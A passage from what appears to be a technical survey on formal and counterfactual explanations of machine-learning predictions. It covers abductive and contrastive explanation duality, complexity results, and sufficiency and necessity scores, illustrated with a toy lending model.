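Ignatiev and colleagues derived the theorem from work on fault diagnosis that Raymond Reiter published in 1987. The statements "has a job", "has no guarantor", "has no collateral" and "the lender approves" cannot all be true. An AXp is a minimal group of feature values that contradicts "the lender approves". A CXp is a minimal group of feature values whose removal resolves the contradiction, much as replacing a faulty part makes a machine's behavior consistent with its design.

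| Classifier | Input | AXps | CXps |
|---|---|---|---|
| toy lender | (1,0,0) | {2,3} | {2}, {3} |
| toy lender | (0,0,0) | {1,3}, {2,3} | {3}, {1,2} |
| $x_1$ or $x_2$ | (1,1) | {1}, {2} | {1,2} |
| $x_1$ and $x_2$ | (1,1) | {1,2} | {1}, {2} |
| $x_1$ or $x_2$ | (1,0) | {1} | {1} |

For the refused applicant, {2,3} is the only minimal set that intersects both {2} and {3}. In the second row, an applicant with no job, guarantor, or collateral could reverse the refusal with collateral alone, or with a job and a guarantor together. To rule out both possibilities, an explanation must include her lack of collateral and either her lack of a job or her lack of a guarantor.

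Under the OR classifier, either of two facts is enough for approval. If the applicant has both, one fact explains the approval, but both must be removed to reverse it. The AND classifier requires both facts, so the explanation needs both, but removing either one reverses the decision. With ten features instead of two, OR would need one feature to explain the approval and ten to reverse it, while AND would need ten to explain it and one to reverse it. The last row shows that these sizes also depend on the input. Marques-Silva uses this case with a one-neuron network that computes OR, where the same single feature explains the decision and, if changed, reverses it.

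Two consequences are useful even without the full lists. First, a feature belongs to some AXp if and only if it belongs to some CXp. The refused applicant's job appears in no AXp and no CXp, so it is irrelevant under both kinds of explanation. Second, a feature can flip the prediction by itself if and only if every AXp contains it.

Ignatiev and colleagues used single-feature flips to inspect a tree-based model that distinguished real handwritten digits from computer-generated ones. For one real 6, changing any one of many pixels near the image's edge was enough to flip the prediction. The generated images often had gray pixels there, so the model had learned to detect a flaw in the image generator. By the duality, every sufficient subset for that 6 must include all of those pixels.

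### What the duality does not preserve

The duality doesn't determine which kind of explanation will be shorter, so their lengths have to be measured. In 2020, Ignatiev and colleagues listed every AXp and CXp for the predictions of tree ensembles on six datasets. The average AXp had between 1.9 and 7.5 features, depending on the dataset, and the average CXp had between 1.4 and 3.6. In this respect the models were more like AND at (1,1), where the AXp is longer than the CXps, than like OR.

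The exact relation also links the complete list of AXps to the complete list of CXps. Someone who knows one CXp knows only that every AXp contains at least one of its features. On the German credit dataset, a prediction had 59 AXps and 67 CXps on average, so a method that returns one of each leaves most of them out. The two lists can also differ greatly in length. Suppose approval requires at least one document from each of 20 pairs, and an applicant has all 40. There are 20 CXps, one for each pair, but each AXp contains one document from every pair, so there are 2^20 = 1,048,576 AXps.

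The theorem also requires that a change to any other prediction counts as a flip. In the earlier example of choosing where to take a friend, a mild temperature and a love of climbing lead to the mountain. Only a change in temperature leads to the beach, so {temperature} is the only minimal flip to that class. But a mild temperature alone is not sufficient for the mountain, because it guarantees only that the destination is not the beach.

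The exact relation fails when subsets only have to meet a probability threshold. *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* (Izza, Huang and colleagues, 2022) studies subsets that preserve the prediction with at least a given probability, because exact AXps are often too long to be useful. At a threshold of 70%, the lack of collateral is enough for the refused applicant, as with Anchors. For flips, a subset passes if the probability of approval is at least 70% when the features inside it vary at random and the others stay fixed. Only {2,3} passes, at 75%. Its minimal hitting sets are {2} and {3}, so under the exact relation each would be sufficient for refusal, but the lack of a guarantor alone gives a refusal only half the time.

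Adding a feature to a subset can now lower the probability that the prediction is preserved. The job together with the lack of collateral preserves the refusal only half the time, so {3} passes the threshold and {1,3} does not. Removing one feature at a time is therefore no longer a reliable test of minimality, because a much smaller subset may pass even if every subset with one feature fewer fails. Izza and colleagues accept this risk and stop when no single feature can be removed. For decision trees this takes polynomial time, and in their experiments usually no proper subset of the result passed either.

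### Why the smallest reason is harder to find than the smallest flip

*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) compares how hard different questions are to answer for three kinds of model with binary features: decision diagrams, perceptrons and neural networks. A *decision diagram* is a flowchart that tests each feature at most once on any path. Decision trees are a special case. A *perceptron* adds up weighted features and compares the total with a threshold. The neural networks have one or more hidden layers.

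| Question | Decision diagrams | Perceptrons | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a flip with at most $k$ changes? | polynomial | polynomial | NP-complete |
| Is there a sufficient subset with at most $k$ features? | NP-complete | polynomial | $\Sigma_2^p$-complete |
| Is this subset sufficient? | polynomial | polynomial | coNP-complete |
| How many inputs with these values are in class 1? | polynomial | #P-complete | #P-complete |

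A problem is in NP if a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, and in coNP if it can quickly check a counterexample. A problem is in $\Sigma_2^p$ if checking a proposed solution is a coNP problem. #P contains the problems of counting solutions to NP problems. The complete problems for a class are the hardest problems in it.

The difference between the first two rows comes from the quantifiers:

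$$\text{flip:}\quad \exists\, x' \text{ with at most } k \text{ changes}:\; f(x') \neq f(x)$$

$$\text{sufficient subset:}\quad \exists\, S \text{ with } |S| \le k,\; \forall z:\; f(x_S; z_{\bar S}) = f(x)$$

One run of the network is enough to confirm a proposed flip, but a subset is sufficient only if none of the ways of filling in the other features changes the prediction. With 40 binary features outside the subset, there are about a trillion ways to check.

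Finding the smallest flip is still hard when the model is a neural network. Barceló and colleagues build a network whose inputs represent the vertices of a graph and that outputs 1 if the selected vertices touch every edge. When no vertices are selected, the smallest flip is the smallest set of vertices that touches every edge, and finding that set is an NP-complete problem.

The duality explains why the smallest sufficient subset is hard to find for a decision tree. The "for all" does not explain it, because checking sufficiency is easy there. Each leaf with a different class gives one possible flip, consisting of the features where the input departs from the path to that leaf. An algorithm can find the smallest flip by going through these leaves and picking the one that needs the fewest changes. A sufficient subset has to block all of these leaves at once, so the smallest one is a smallest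 hitting set, which is NP-hard to find in general.

Perceptrons avoid the problem because both questions can be answered from one ranking of the features. Suppose a lender gives three points for collateral, two for a job and one for a guarantor, and approves anyone with at least four. An applicant with all three has six points. Removing the most valuable item, the collateral, flips the decision. Keeping the two most valuable, the collateral and the job, guarantees five points, so they are sufficient.

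The last row of the table matters for the information objective because, if all inputs are equally likely, counting how many of the inputs with certain values are in class 1 amounts to calculating the precision of an explanation. Counting exactly is #P-complete even for a perceptron, although deciding whether the precision is 100% is easy. A fast algorithm can approximate the count for perceptrons, but under standard assumptions no such algorithm exists for neural networks.

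These are all worst-case results about the *smallest* explanation. Finding a minimal one takes at most one solver call per feature, though each call may be slow.

The difficulty of finding these subsets can also depend on the kind of input. *Additive Models Explained* (Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz, 2025) studies models that add up a separate function of each feature. If each feature has a small fixed set of values, an algorithm can find both the smallest flipping subset and the smallest sufficient subset in polynomial time by trying every value of each feature separately and then ranking the features as for a perceptron. If the features are continuous and the functions are neural networks, finding the smallest flipping subset is NP-complete and finding the smallest sufficient subset is coNP-hard.

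### Averaging over all inputs makes the problem easier

Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, express each of these problems as finding a small subset whose score reaches a threshold. For a local sufficient subset, the score is the probability that the prediction stays the same, and for a global one it is that probability averaged over all inputs. The table shows how much each score changes in the toy lender when a subset gains the first feature, the job.

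| Features already in the subset | Change in the score for (1,0,0) | Change in the average score |
|---|---|---|
| none | −0.125 | +0.031 |
| guarantor | 0 | +0.063 |
| collateral | −0.250 | +0.063 |
| guarantor and collateral | 0 | +0.125 |

The changes for the single applicant follow no simple pattern, but the average score never falls as features are added, which makes it *monotone*. Mutual information is likewise never negative, although pointwise information can be. The gain from adding a feature also grows as the subset grows, a property called *supermodularity*. Bassan and colleagues prove that the average score for sufficient subsets is always monotone, and is supermodular when the features are independent. The average score for contrastive subsets is also monotone, but its gains shrink as the subset grows, which makes it *submodular*. The gains reverse because a subset's contrastive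 score is 1 minus the sufficient score of the features outside it.

Monotonicity makes removing one feature at a time reliable again. If the distribution over inputs comes from a fixed dataset, this procedure finds a minimal global subset of either kind in polynomial time for any model that predicts quickly. The same task is NP-hard for a single prediction of a neural network or a tree ensemble.

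The smallest global subset is harder to find, but when features are independent, an algorithm that repeatedly adds the most useful feature finds a subset whose size is within a known factor of the minimum. For contrastive subsets, this factor grows only with the logarithm of the dataset's size. For sufficient subsets, it also has a term that depends on how strongly the features interact. For a single prediction, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee any bounded factor unless P = NP, even if the dataset contains just one input.

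These fast algorithms would not help the refused applicant, because they find the features that matter for the lender's decisions on average. For the toy lender, the average score overstates how much the job matters in her case.

### A flip with a guarantee

An ordinary counterfactual guarantees a different prediction at only one point, so finding a guarantor may not help the refused applicant if she has lost her job by then. In 2026, Ignatiev and colleagues addressed this by combining a CXp with an AXp. Their *conjunctive counterfactual explanation* has three parts: the features to change, a counterfactual point that supplies their new values, and a *support set* of features that must keep their current values. The new prediction holds whatever values the other features take.

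The method first finds a CXp. It starts with every feature free to change and fixes them one at a time at their original values, as long as a flip is still possible. The solver returns a counterfactual point for the features that remain free. The method then explains the new prediction at that point by looking for an AXp that contains all the changed features. The other features in this AXp form the support set.

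For the refused applicant, one CXp is the guarantor, and changing that feature gives the counterfactual point (1,1,0). The AXp for the approval at that point is {1,2}, so the support set contains only the job. The full explanation is that adding a guarantor while keeping the job leads to approval, with or without collateral. The other CXp, collateral, has an empty support set because collateral alone ensures approval.

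An AXp that contains all the changed features always exists. If some sufficient subset for the new prediction left out a changed feature, that feature could return to its original value without undoing the flip. Fewer changes would then have been enough, which contradicts the minimality of the CXp. The guarantee therefore requires keeping more features the same but no additional changes.

Ignatiev and colleagues measured how much longer the list gets on 3,755 predictions from 21 datasets with 7 to 60 features. The models were tree ensembles with 50 trees per class and small neural networks with hidden layers of 16 and 8 neurons.

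| Average per prediction | Tree ensembles | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|
| features in an AXp for the original prediction | 9.0 | 19.7 |
| features to change | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| features in the support set | 8.2 | 20.6 |
| features in the full guarantee | 10.2 | 22.6 |
| share of features that are free | 58.3% | 17.4% |
| time for the full guarantee | 2.1 seconds | 0.3 seconds |

For the tree ensembles, counterfactuals are much shorter than sufficient subsets when only the changed features are counted (2.0 features against 9.0), in large part because this count leaves out what has to stay the same. The changes describe a single point, while a sufficient subset covers every input that shares its values. A counterfactual that offers the same kind of guarantee is slightly longer than the sufficient subset.

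The share of free features makes the guarantees for tree ensembles look broader than they are, because it includes features the model never uses. Of the features the models used, 48.9% were free. On a dataset of DNA sequences, the model used only one of 58 features, and the free features were the 57 (98.3%) it did not use.

For the neural networks, 21.8% of the guarantees covered only the counterfactual point. The solver often returned a point just across the decision boundary, where almost any further change could undo the flip. When Ignatiev and colleagues had the solver change the same features but choose a point farther from the boundary, that share fell to 11.8% and the share of free features rose to 22.2%.

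On the tree ensembles, finding an AXp took 1.5 seconds on average and finding a CXp took 0.8 seconds, so the full guarantee took about as long as the two together. Listing all the closest counterfactual points, as Lewis's rule for ties would require, was far slower and hit the five-minute limit for 428 of the 3,755 predictions. The completed runs found 118 closest points on average and as many as 17,697 for a single prediction.

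### Comparison with point-based searches

Ignatiev and colleagues also ran DiCE, Growing Spheres and Wachter's method on the same predictions. The table shows the average number of changed features and the share of cases in which the guaranteed counterfactual changed no more features than the other method.

| Method | Tree ensembles | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed counterfactual | 2.0 | 2.1 |
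| DiCE | 2.3 (87%) | 2.1 (80%) |
| Growing Spheres | 3.5 (95%) | 9.8 (97%) |
| Wachter's method | 20.6 (100%) | 20.1 (99.7%) |

The comparison disadvantages Wachter's method, which minimizes the total size of the changes rather than their number. Wachter's method also returned no valid counterfactual for 8% of the tree-ensemble predictions and 11% of the neural-network predictions. DiCE was the closest competitor. It was faster on the tree ensembles, at 0.5 seconds on average, and for the neural networks it changed fewer features than the guaranteed counterfactual in about 20% of cases. This is possible because a CXp is subset-minimal but not necessarily the smallest set of features that can flip the prediction. The guaranteed method also ignores how far each feature moves, so its single change may be large.

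A user of DiCE could get a similar guarantee by computing an AXp for the point that DiCE returns. For the tree ensembles, this left almost as many features free as the guaranteed counterfactual did, 57.3% against 58.3%. But in 22.6% of cases the AXp left out at least one feature that DiCE had changed, so that change was unnecessary for the new prediction. For example, in the pair of counterfactuals that DiCE's default weights favor for the toy lender, the second point, (0,0,1), adds collateral and takes away the job, but the AXp for that approval is the collateral alone. The same check found unnecessary changes in 0.7% of the points from Growing Spheres, which resets small changes after its search, and in 99.2% of those from Wachter's method.

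## Scoring one subset for both sufficiency and necessity

A sufficient subset and a flipping subset usually contain different features, so giving both explanations usually requires two lists. Some methods instead look for a single subset for which the model makes the same prediction when given only those features and a different one when given only the others. Few subsets meet both conditions exactly, so the methods score how close each one comes.

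### Keeping a region and removing it

Dabkowski and Gal (2017), in *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*, defined the two tests for images. The *smallest sufficient region* is the smallest part of an image that allows a confident classification by itself, and the *smallest destroying region* is the smallest part whose removal prevents a confident classification. In a photograph of seals, the sufficient region showed a single seal, including part of its face and whiskers, and the classifier was over 90% confident. The destroying region was much larger because it had to cover all the evidence of seals.

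They trained a network to draw one mask $M$ that serves as both regions, by minimizing

$$\lambda_1 \mathrm{TV}(M)+\lambda_2 \mathrm{AV}(M)-\ln f_c\big(\Phi(X,M)\big)+\lambda_3 f_c\big(\Phi(X,1-M)\big)^{\lambda_4}$$

Here $f_c$ is the classifier's probability for the class, and $\Phi$ keeps the region selected by the mask and fills in the rest of the image. The first two terms favor smooth and small masks. The third penalizes a low probability when only the region remains, and the fourth penalizes a high probability when the region is removed. With the paper's settings, $\lambda_3=5$ and $\lambda_4=0.3$, lowering the probability in the fourth term from 1% to 0.1% still reduces the loss by 0.63. The network therefore keeps removing evidence after the class probability is already low.

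The fill can add evidence of its own, as when a green patch suggests grass and makes "giraffe" more likely. Dabkowski and Gal therefore switched at random between a blurred copy of the image and a plain color with noise. *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation* (2018) samples the missing pixels from a generative model instead.

For text, DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, turned the two tests into scores. Let $m(\cdot)$ be the probability of the class that the model originally predicted, and $r$ the selected words:

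$$\text{sufficiency}=m(x)-m(r),\qquad \text{comprehensiveness}=m(x)-m(x\setminus r)$$

A good selection has a *low* sufficiency score and a high comprehensiveness score. For methods that rank words, each score is the average over selections of the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the words. The table gives comprehensiveness first and sufficiency second.

| Task | Attention weights | LIME | Random words |
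|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | 0.129 / 0.097 | 0.187 / 0.093 | 0.058 / 0.330 |
| Fact checking (FEVER) | 0.037 / 0.122 | 0.212 / 0.014 | 0.034 / 0.122 |
| Inference between sentences (e-SNLI) | 0.105 / 0.583 | 0.437 / 0.389 | 0.081 / 0.487 |

On film reviews, attention and LIME have almost the same sufficiency score but different comprehensiveness scores. On fact checking, attention does hardly better than randomly chosen words on either measure.

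Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020) found in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* that words people mark as evidence do not necessarily do well on these scores. Both scores depend on the model, which may not use the words a person would.

### Two gaps and a weight

Bharti and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)*, gave the combined search a general form. Let $f_S(x)$ be the model's average output when the features in $S$ keep their values and the others come from a fill-in distribution. With no features kept, this is the model's overall average, $f_\emptyset$. They define two gaps, here with absolute difference as the distance:

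$$\Delta^{\mathrm{suf}}(S)=|f(x)-f_S(x)|,\qquad \Delta^{\mathrm{nec}}(S)=|f_{\bar S}(x)-f_\emptyset|$$

The first gap is small if the selected features alone reproduce the output. The second is small if the output returns to its average once they are gone. The method looks for the subset of at most $k$ features that minimizes

$$\Delta^{\mathrm{uni}}(S)=\alpha\,\Delta^{\mathrm{suf}}(S)+(1-\alpha)\,\Delta^{\mathrm{nec}}(S)$$

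For the toy lender, take the output to be the probability of approval. It is 0 for the refused applicant and 0.625 on average.

| Facts selected | Output with only these | Output without these | Sufficiency gap | Necessity gap | Combined, $\alpha=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| job | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.625 | 0.688 |
| no guarantor | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.313 |
| no collateral | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.188 |
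| no guarantor, no collateral | 0 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.063 |
| all three | 0 | 0.625 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With a limit of two features, the method picks the same pair as the information objective. The pair's necessity gap is not zero, because removing the pair leaves only the job, which raises the chance of approval above the average. The formula penalizes this overshoot, although it arguably makes the pair a better explanation of a refusal. The whole input always scores a perfect 0, so the method needs the limit on size.

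A first lemma bounds both gaps in terms of the combined error $\varepsilon$. The sufficiency gap is at most $\varepsilon/\alpha$, and the necessity gap is at most $\varepsilon/(1-\alpha)$. At $\alpha=0.9$, a combined error of 0.05 keeps the sufficiency gap below 0.056 but allows a necessity gap of up to 0.5.

A second lemma gives conditions under which a sufficient set and a necessary set must share a feature. Both gaps must be within a tolerance $\varepsilon$ that is less than half the distance between $f(x)$ and the average. One of the sets must also stay within the tolerance when it gains more features. Suppose the sufficient set does, and the two sets share no feature. Removing the necessary set would then leave the whole sufficient set in place, so the output would be within $\varepsilon$ of $f(x)$. The output would also be within $\varepsilon$ of the average, because the removed set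 is necessary. Then $f(x)$ and the average would be at most $2\varepsilon$ apart, which contradicts the first condition. The lemma is a graded version of the exact rule that every sufficient subset shares a feature with every contrastive one.

If each set's error stays within the tolerance as features are added, then by a theorem their union has a combined error of at most $\varepsilon$. The union is at least as large as the larger set and, because the sets overlap, smaller than the sum of their sizes. In the toy lender example with a tolerance of 0.125, the lack of collateral is necessary and the two lacks together are sufficient, so the union contains both.

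The theorem does not show that the union is the smallest such set. At a tolerance of 0.2, the smallest sufficient set is still the pair, but the lack of collateral alone has a combined error of 0.188. Its sufficiency gap of 0.25 exceeds the tolerance, but its small necessity gap makes up for this.

Bharti and colleagues also connect the gaps to conditional independence. Suppose the fill-in values follow the data's conditional distribution and the model returns the expected label for each input. A small sufficiency gap then means that the other features add little information about the expected label once the selected values are known. A small necessity gap means that the other features alone predict the label little better than the average does. Both statements apply only to this input's values, whereas ordinary conditional independence covers all values. For a yes-or-no prediction, a necessity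 gap of zero means that the other features' values carry zero pointwise information about the prediction.

### Returning to the average need not flip the class

If most of a model's predictions fall in one class, its average output may fall there too. Suppose again that only one applicant in ten has collateral, so the average chance of approval is 0.325. The two facts with the smallest necessity gap are now the job and the lack of a guarantor. Without them the chance of approval is 0.25, only 0.075 from the average, yet a refusal is still three times as likely as an approval. This kind of necessity is closer to deleting information than to flipping the prediction.

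The same thing happened when Bharti and colleagues explained a network that detects hemorrhages in brain CT images, replacing removed pixels with those of the mean training image. In one scan with several hemorrhages in both frontal lobes, the sufficient region covered only those in the left lobe. The necessary region covered all of them, and masking it returned the output to about 0.64, the value for the mean image. With a cutoff of 0.5, the network would still classify the scan as showing a hemorrhage.

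Bharti and colleagues also ran the objective on the scans with $\alpha$ at 0, 0.5 and 1, which shows what each half contributes. Regions optimized for sufficiency alone marked one or two hemorrhages but never all of them, while those optimized for necessity alone included at least part of every hemorrhage. The combined regions were nearly identical to the necessary ones and larger than the sufficient ones. On 20 scans, several existing methods, including Integrated Gradients, found sufficient regions, but none found necessary ones. Those methods had not optimized for necessity, so this result is only weak evidence of how well they do what they were designed to do.

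In a second test, a network with 94% accuracy classified celebrity photographs by whether the person was smiling. The sufficient region was the smile. When a generative model redrew that region from the rest of the face, it kept producing smiles, because the eyes and dimples still indicated one. The necessary region, which was also sufficient, added mainly the eyes and dimples to the smile. When the model redrew this larger region, half the faces had no smile.

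On tabular data, the selected features depended heavily on $\alpha$, so no value of $\alpha$ is a neutral default. Bharti and colleagues explained 100 income predictions from each of two ten-feature models, a linear model and a random forest. With three features allowed, the selected set moved steadily away from the set chosen for necessity alone as $\alpha$ rose. With six allowed, most of the change came as soon as sufficiency had any weight. With nine allowed, the linear model's sets changed little until $\alpha$ passed 0.8 and then changed sharply.

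### Two more ways to measure necessity

Watson and colleagues measure the sufficiency of a fact $x$ for an outcome $y$ as $P(y\mid x)$ and its necessity as $P(x\mid y)$. If the fact is used as a rule to predict the outcome, sufficiency is the rule's precision and necessity is its recall, the share of cases with outcome $y$ that the rule catches. In this scheme, a counterfactual explanation is a change that is sufficient for the *other* outcome.

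Mothilal and Tan use a similar measure of sufficiency but turn their own definition of necessity into a share. It is the share of cases with the same feature values and the same outcome in which changing only those values can reverse the prediction. The table applies both definitions to refusals by the toy lender.

| Facts | Sufficiency | Necessity as recall | Necessity as power to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
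| job | 1/4 | 1/3 | 0 |
| no guarantor | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| no collateral | 3/4 | 1 | 1 |
| no guarantor, no collateral | 1 | 2/3 | 1 |

Adding the missing guarantor to an explanation that cites the missing collateral makes it fully sufficient. This also lowers recall from 1 to 2/3, because fewer refused applicants fit the longer description, but it doesn't change the explanation's power to reverse the decision. A claim that an explanation is "90% necessary" therefore means little without the definition of necessity used.

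Watson and colleagues deal with falling recall by returning several explanations. Their method, LENS, lists every minimal condition whose sufficiency reaches a threshold and reports the recall of the whole list. When LENS is applied to the toy lender with the threshold set to 1, "no guarantor and no collateral" and "no job and no collateral" together cover all three refusals.

On short movie reviews, LENS found one set of words that was both sufficient and necessary for a prediction. A sentiment model had wrongly rated "read book forget movie" as positive. Keeping "read", "forget" and "movie" was enough to preserve that rating, and replacing any one of the three with "plate" flipped it. Watson and colleagues chose "plate" because the model rated the usual placeholder for unknown words as positive. On 100 predictions from German credit data, Anchors missed its required precision of 90% in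 14% of cases, and LENS never did. But LENS has to go through all the subsets, so it cannot handle raw images or long texts unless someone first groups the features.

### How often the two kinds of method name the same features

Mothilal and Tan compared LIME and SHAP with rankings they derived from counterfactuals. Their importance score for a feature is the share of counterfactuals that change it. They used 200 test inputs per dataset and requested up to eight counterfactuals for each input.

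| Dataset | Features | Agreement of counterfactual rankings with LIME and SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| LendingClub | 8 | high |
| Adult-Income | 8 | falls as the number of counterfactuals per input grows |
| German-Credit | 20 | for DiCE, correlation below 0.25 and sometimes negative; for Wachter's method, moderate |
| Hospital admission | 222 | for DiCE, weak with SHAP and absent at six or eight counterfactuals; stronger with LIME |

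The agreement on LendingClub comes from one dominant feature, the lender's own loan grade, which LIME ranked first for 98% of inputs and SHAP for 73%. On German-Credit, the two features that DiCE changed most often, in 98% of cases, were only 13th and 18th in LIME's ranking.

A two-feature model shows how such differences arise. It returns class 1 if $0.45x_1+0.1x_2\ge 0.5$, and the input is (1,1). LIME gives $x_1$ a score of 0.34 and $x_2$ a score of 0.07, roughly in proportion to their weights. DiCE scores them nearly equally, at 0.975 and 0.967, because lowering either feature far enough flips the class.

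Part of the disagreement is specific to DiCE, whose diversity term spreads the changes over many features. On German-Credit, Wachter's method ranked features more like LIME and SHAP than like DiCE. On the hospital data, even the correlation between LIME and SHAP was almost zero. The choice between attribution and counterfactuals is therefore only one source of the differences.

Mothilal and Tan also let the counterfactual search change only one of the three features that LIME or SHAP ranked highest. On German-Credit, this flipped the prediction less than half the time, while changing the features outside the top three almost always flipped it. That comparison favors the lower-ranked features because it compares one feature with 17.

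### The same pairing in graphs and event sequences

A graph neural network makes predictions about networks of connected items, such as the atoms in a molecule. GNNExplainer looks for a small subgraph that has the most mutual information with the prediction, and CF-GNNExplainer looks for the fewest connections whose deletion flips it. CF², which Tan and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations*, combines the two aims. *On the Probability of Necessity and Sufficiency of Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (2022) writes its objective as

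$$\min_{G'} \; C(G')\quad\text{subject to}\quad \alpha S_f(G')+(1-\alpha)S_c(G')>\lambda$$

$C$ is the complexity of the explanation $G'$, $S_f$ is its strength when kept, $S_c$ is its strength when removed, and $\alpha$ is 0.6. *Counterfactual Learning on Graphs* (2023) describes how CF² trains for the two strengths. The original label must have the highest probability when only the subgraph is kept, and its probability must fall below the runner-up's by a set margin when the subgraph is removed. CF² therefore aims to change the predicted label, unlike the method of Bharti and colleagues.

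Tan and colleagues measured how often explanations passed the sufficiency test and the necessity test, then combined the two rates into one score. On three datasets with known correct explanations, ranking the methods by this score gave the same order as ranking them by overlap with the correct explanations. The comparison covered only a handful of methods, but it suggests that the score can be used to evaluate methods when the correct explanations aren't known.

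*Learning Marked Temporal Point Process Explanations based on Counterfactual and Factual Reasoning* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to models that predict the time and type of the next event, such as an earthquake or a retweet. An explanation is the smallest set of past events that meets two limits on *perplexity*, a measure of how badly the model predicts what happened next. Perplexity must stay close to its full-history value when the model sees only the selected events, and must rise well above that value when those events are removed.

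Liu and colleagues tested each limit alone on three datasets. Whatever the threshold, each sometimes selected events that predicted the future worse than the events it left out. Using both limits rules this out because the limit for the selected events is stricter than the one for the rest. The next table shows how explanation length depends on each limit for histories of 50 events on the website Stack Overflow. Perplexity is relative to its value for the full history.

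| Perplexity with only the selected events | Perplexity without them | Average number of events selected |
|---|---|---|
| at most 1.96 times | at least 2 times | 14.8 |
| at most 1.25 times | at least 2 times | 22.1 |
| at most 1.11 times | at least 2 times | 26.1 |
| at most 1.01 times | at least 2 times | 34.3 |
| at most 1.11 times | at least 1.67 times | 24.7 |
| at most 1.11 times | at least 3.33 times | 32.1 |

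The default setting, in the third row, selects more than half the history. A greedy search needed 27.7 events and random selection 44.7, so the requirements explain the length more than a poor search does. The method also measures how well the model predicts the events that actually followed, so it explains the model's accuracy rather than its prediction.

### What a single number hides

Requiring both properties prevents some serious omissions, such as an explanation of a brain scan that marks one hemorrhage and ignores the others. Adding the two scores together can hide whether an explanation has either property. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, reversed the sign of ERASER's sufficiency score so that higher is better, and showed that the sum of the two scores cannot exceed 1. The original prediction cancels out of this sum:

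$$\big(m(r)-m(x)\big)+\big(m(x)-m(x\setminus r)\big)=m(r)-m(x\setminus r)$$

With two classes, a selection that gives the original class a probability of 100% when kept and 60% when removed scores 0.4, even though removing it does not flip the prediction. A selection with probabilities of 45% and 5% gets the same score, but the prediction changes when only that selection is kept. The first case is common in practice. In Hsia and colleagues' test on film reviews, the model still gave its original label an average probability of 77.7% after the selected words were removed.

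They also showed that someone who controls the model can inflate the scores. To do this, they added a detector that recognizes whether a text is complete, contains only the selected words or lacks them. Complete texts went to the original model, so its predictions and explanations stayed the same. For the other two kinds, the modified model returned whatever probability would score best. On film reviews, the sum for LIME rose from 0.37 to 0.82. The sum for randomly chosen words rose from −0.05 to 0.77, higher than any method scored without the manipulation. The scores can still help a developer compare explanations of a trusted model, but a company cannot use them to prove to an auditor that its explanations are faithful.

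Even a perfect combined score can fail to show how the features work together. For an applicant who has both facts, the pair has sufficiency and necessity gaps of 0 under both the earlier OR and AND classifiers, and no single fact does as well. The combined search therefore gives the same explanation for both models, although separate searches for sufficient and flipping subsets would distinguish them.

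## Correlated features and inputs that never occur

The copied feature from earlier, $x_4$, always equals collateral ($x_3$) in the data, but the toy lender's rule does not use it. Suppose $x_4$ records whether the applicant has a valuation report. With this feature included, the refused applicant is (1,0,0,0).

The missing report gives as much information about her refusal as the missing collateral does, but adding a report would not change the decision. An information-theoretic objective can therefore select a feature that is evidence of the prediction even if the model does not respond to it, whereas a counterfactual objective selects only features the model responds to.

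Three tests of relevance give three different results for this pair of features:

| Test | Collateral ($x_3$) | Report ($x_4$) |
|---|---|---|
| Information about the decision, taken alone | 0.549 bits | 0.549 bits |
| Information once all other features are known | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Chance of approval if someone sets the feature to 0, or to 1 | 25%, 100% | 62.5%, 62.5% |

Only the test in the last row separates the two features. It applies the causal definition in *Null importance*, under which a feature is irrelevant if the response has the same distribution whatever value the feature is set to.

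The second test, Tan's objective from *Causally-Informed Instance-Wise Feature Selection for Explaining Visual Classifiers*, misses collateral when a copy is present. Tan derives the objective from a causal measure by assuming that *setting* the unselected features has the same effect on the selected ones as *observing* them. That assumption fails here because putting a report in a file does not create collateral. Without the assumption, the causal measure assigns collateral 0.75 bits instead of 0.

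The better answer depends on who is asking. An applicant needs the flip, because if she reads that the missing report explains her refusal, she might pay for a valuation that cannot help her. An auditor may need the evidence. If $x_4$ recorded membership of a protected group, the smallest flips would involve only collateral or a guarantor, and would not show that the lender refuses 75% of one group and nobody in the other. Chen and colleagues note that Shapley values that keep the correlations in the data can reveal a model's implicit dependence on a sensitive feature that its developers left out. They add that a simple check of the correlations can also find features that stand in for the sensitive one.

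### What to put in the gaps

To test whether a subset of features is sufficient, a method must assign values to the other features. A *fixed baseline* sets them to constants such as zero. *Independent draws* sample them from the data without regard to the values of the kept features. *Conditional draws* sample them only from inputs that share those kept values. The table shows the probability that the applicant is still refused under each choice.

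| Facts kept | Others set to 0 | Others set to 1 | Independent draws | Conditional draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 0 | 3/8 | 3/8 |
| no guarantor | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| no collateral | 1 | 0 | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| no report | 1 | 0 | 3/8 | 3/4 |
| no guarantor, no collateral | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| no guarantor, no report | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1 |

If the omitted features are set to zero, even the empty explanation passes, as it did under post-hoc accuracy. The report gets no credit if their values are drawn independently, but as much credit as collateral if they are drawn conditionally, which matches the information objective.

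Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue against conditional draws with a small example. Their model returns $x_1$ and ignores $x_2$, which always equals $x_1$. When both are 1, the output is 1/2 above its average. Shapley values with conditional draws split this difference equally between the two features, so $x_2$ gets 1/4 even though the model ignores it. With unconditional draws, $x_2$ gets 0.

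They distinguish a person's real attributes from the numbers someone enters into a program. The attributes may influence one another, but the output depends only on the numbers, and anyone can enter any combination. Fixing some numbers therefore should not change the distribution of the rest. In their version, the remaining features stay correlated with each other but not with the fixed ones.

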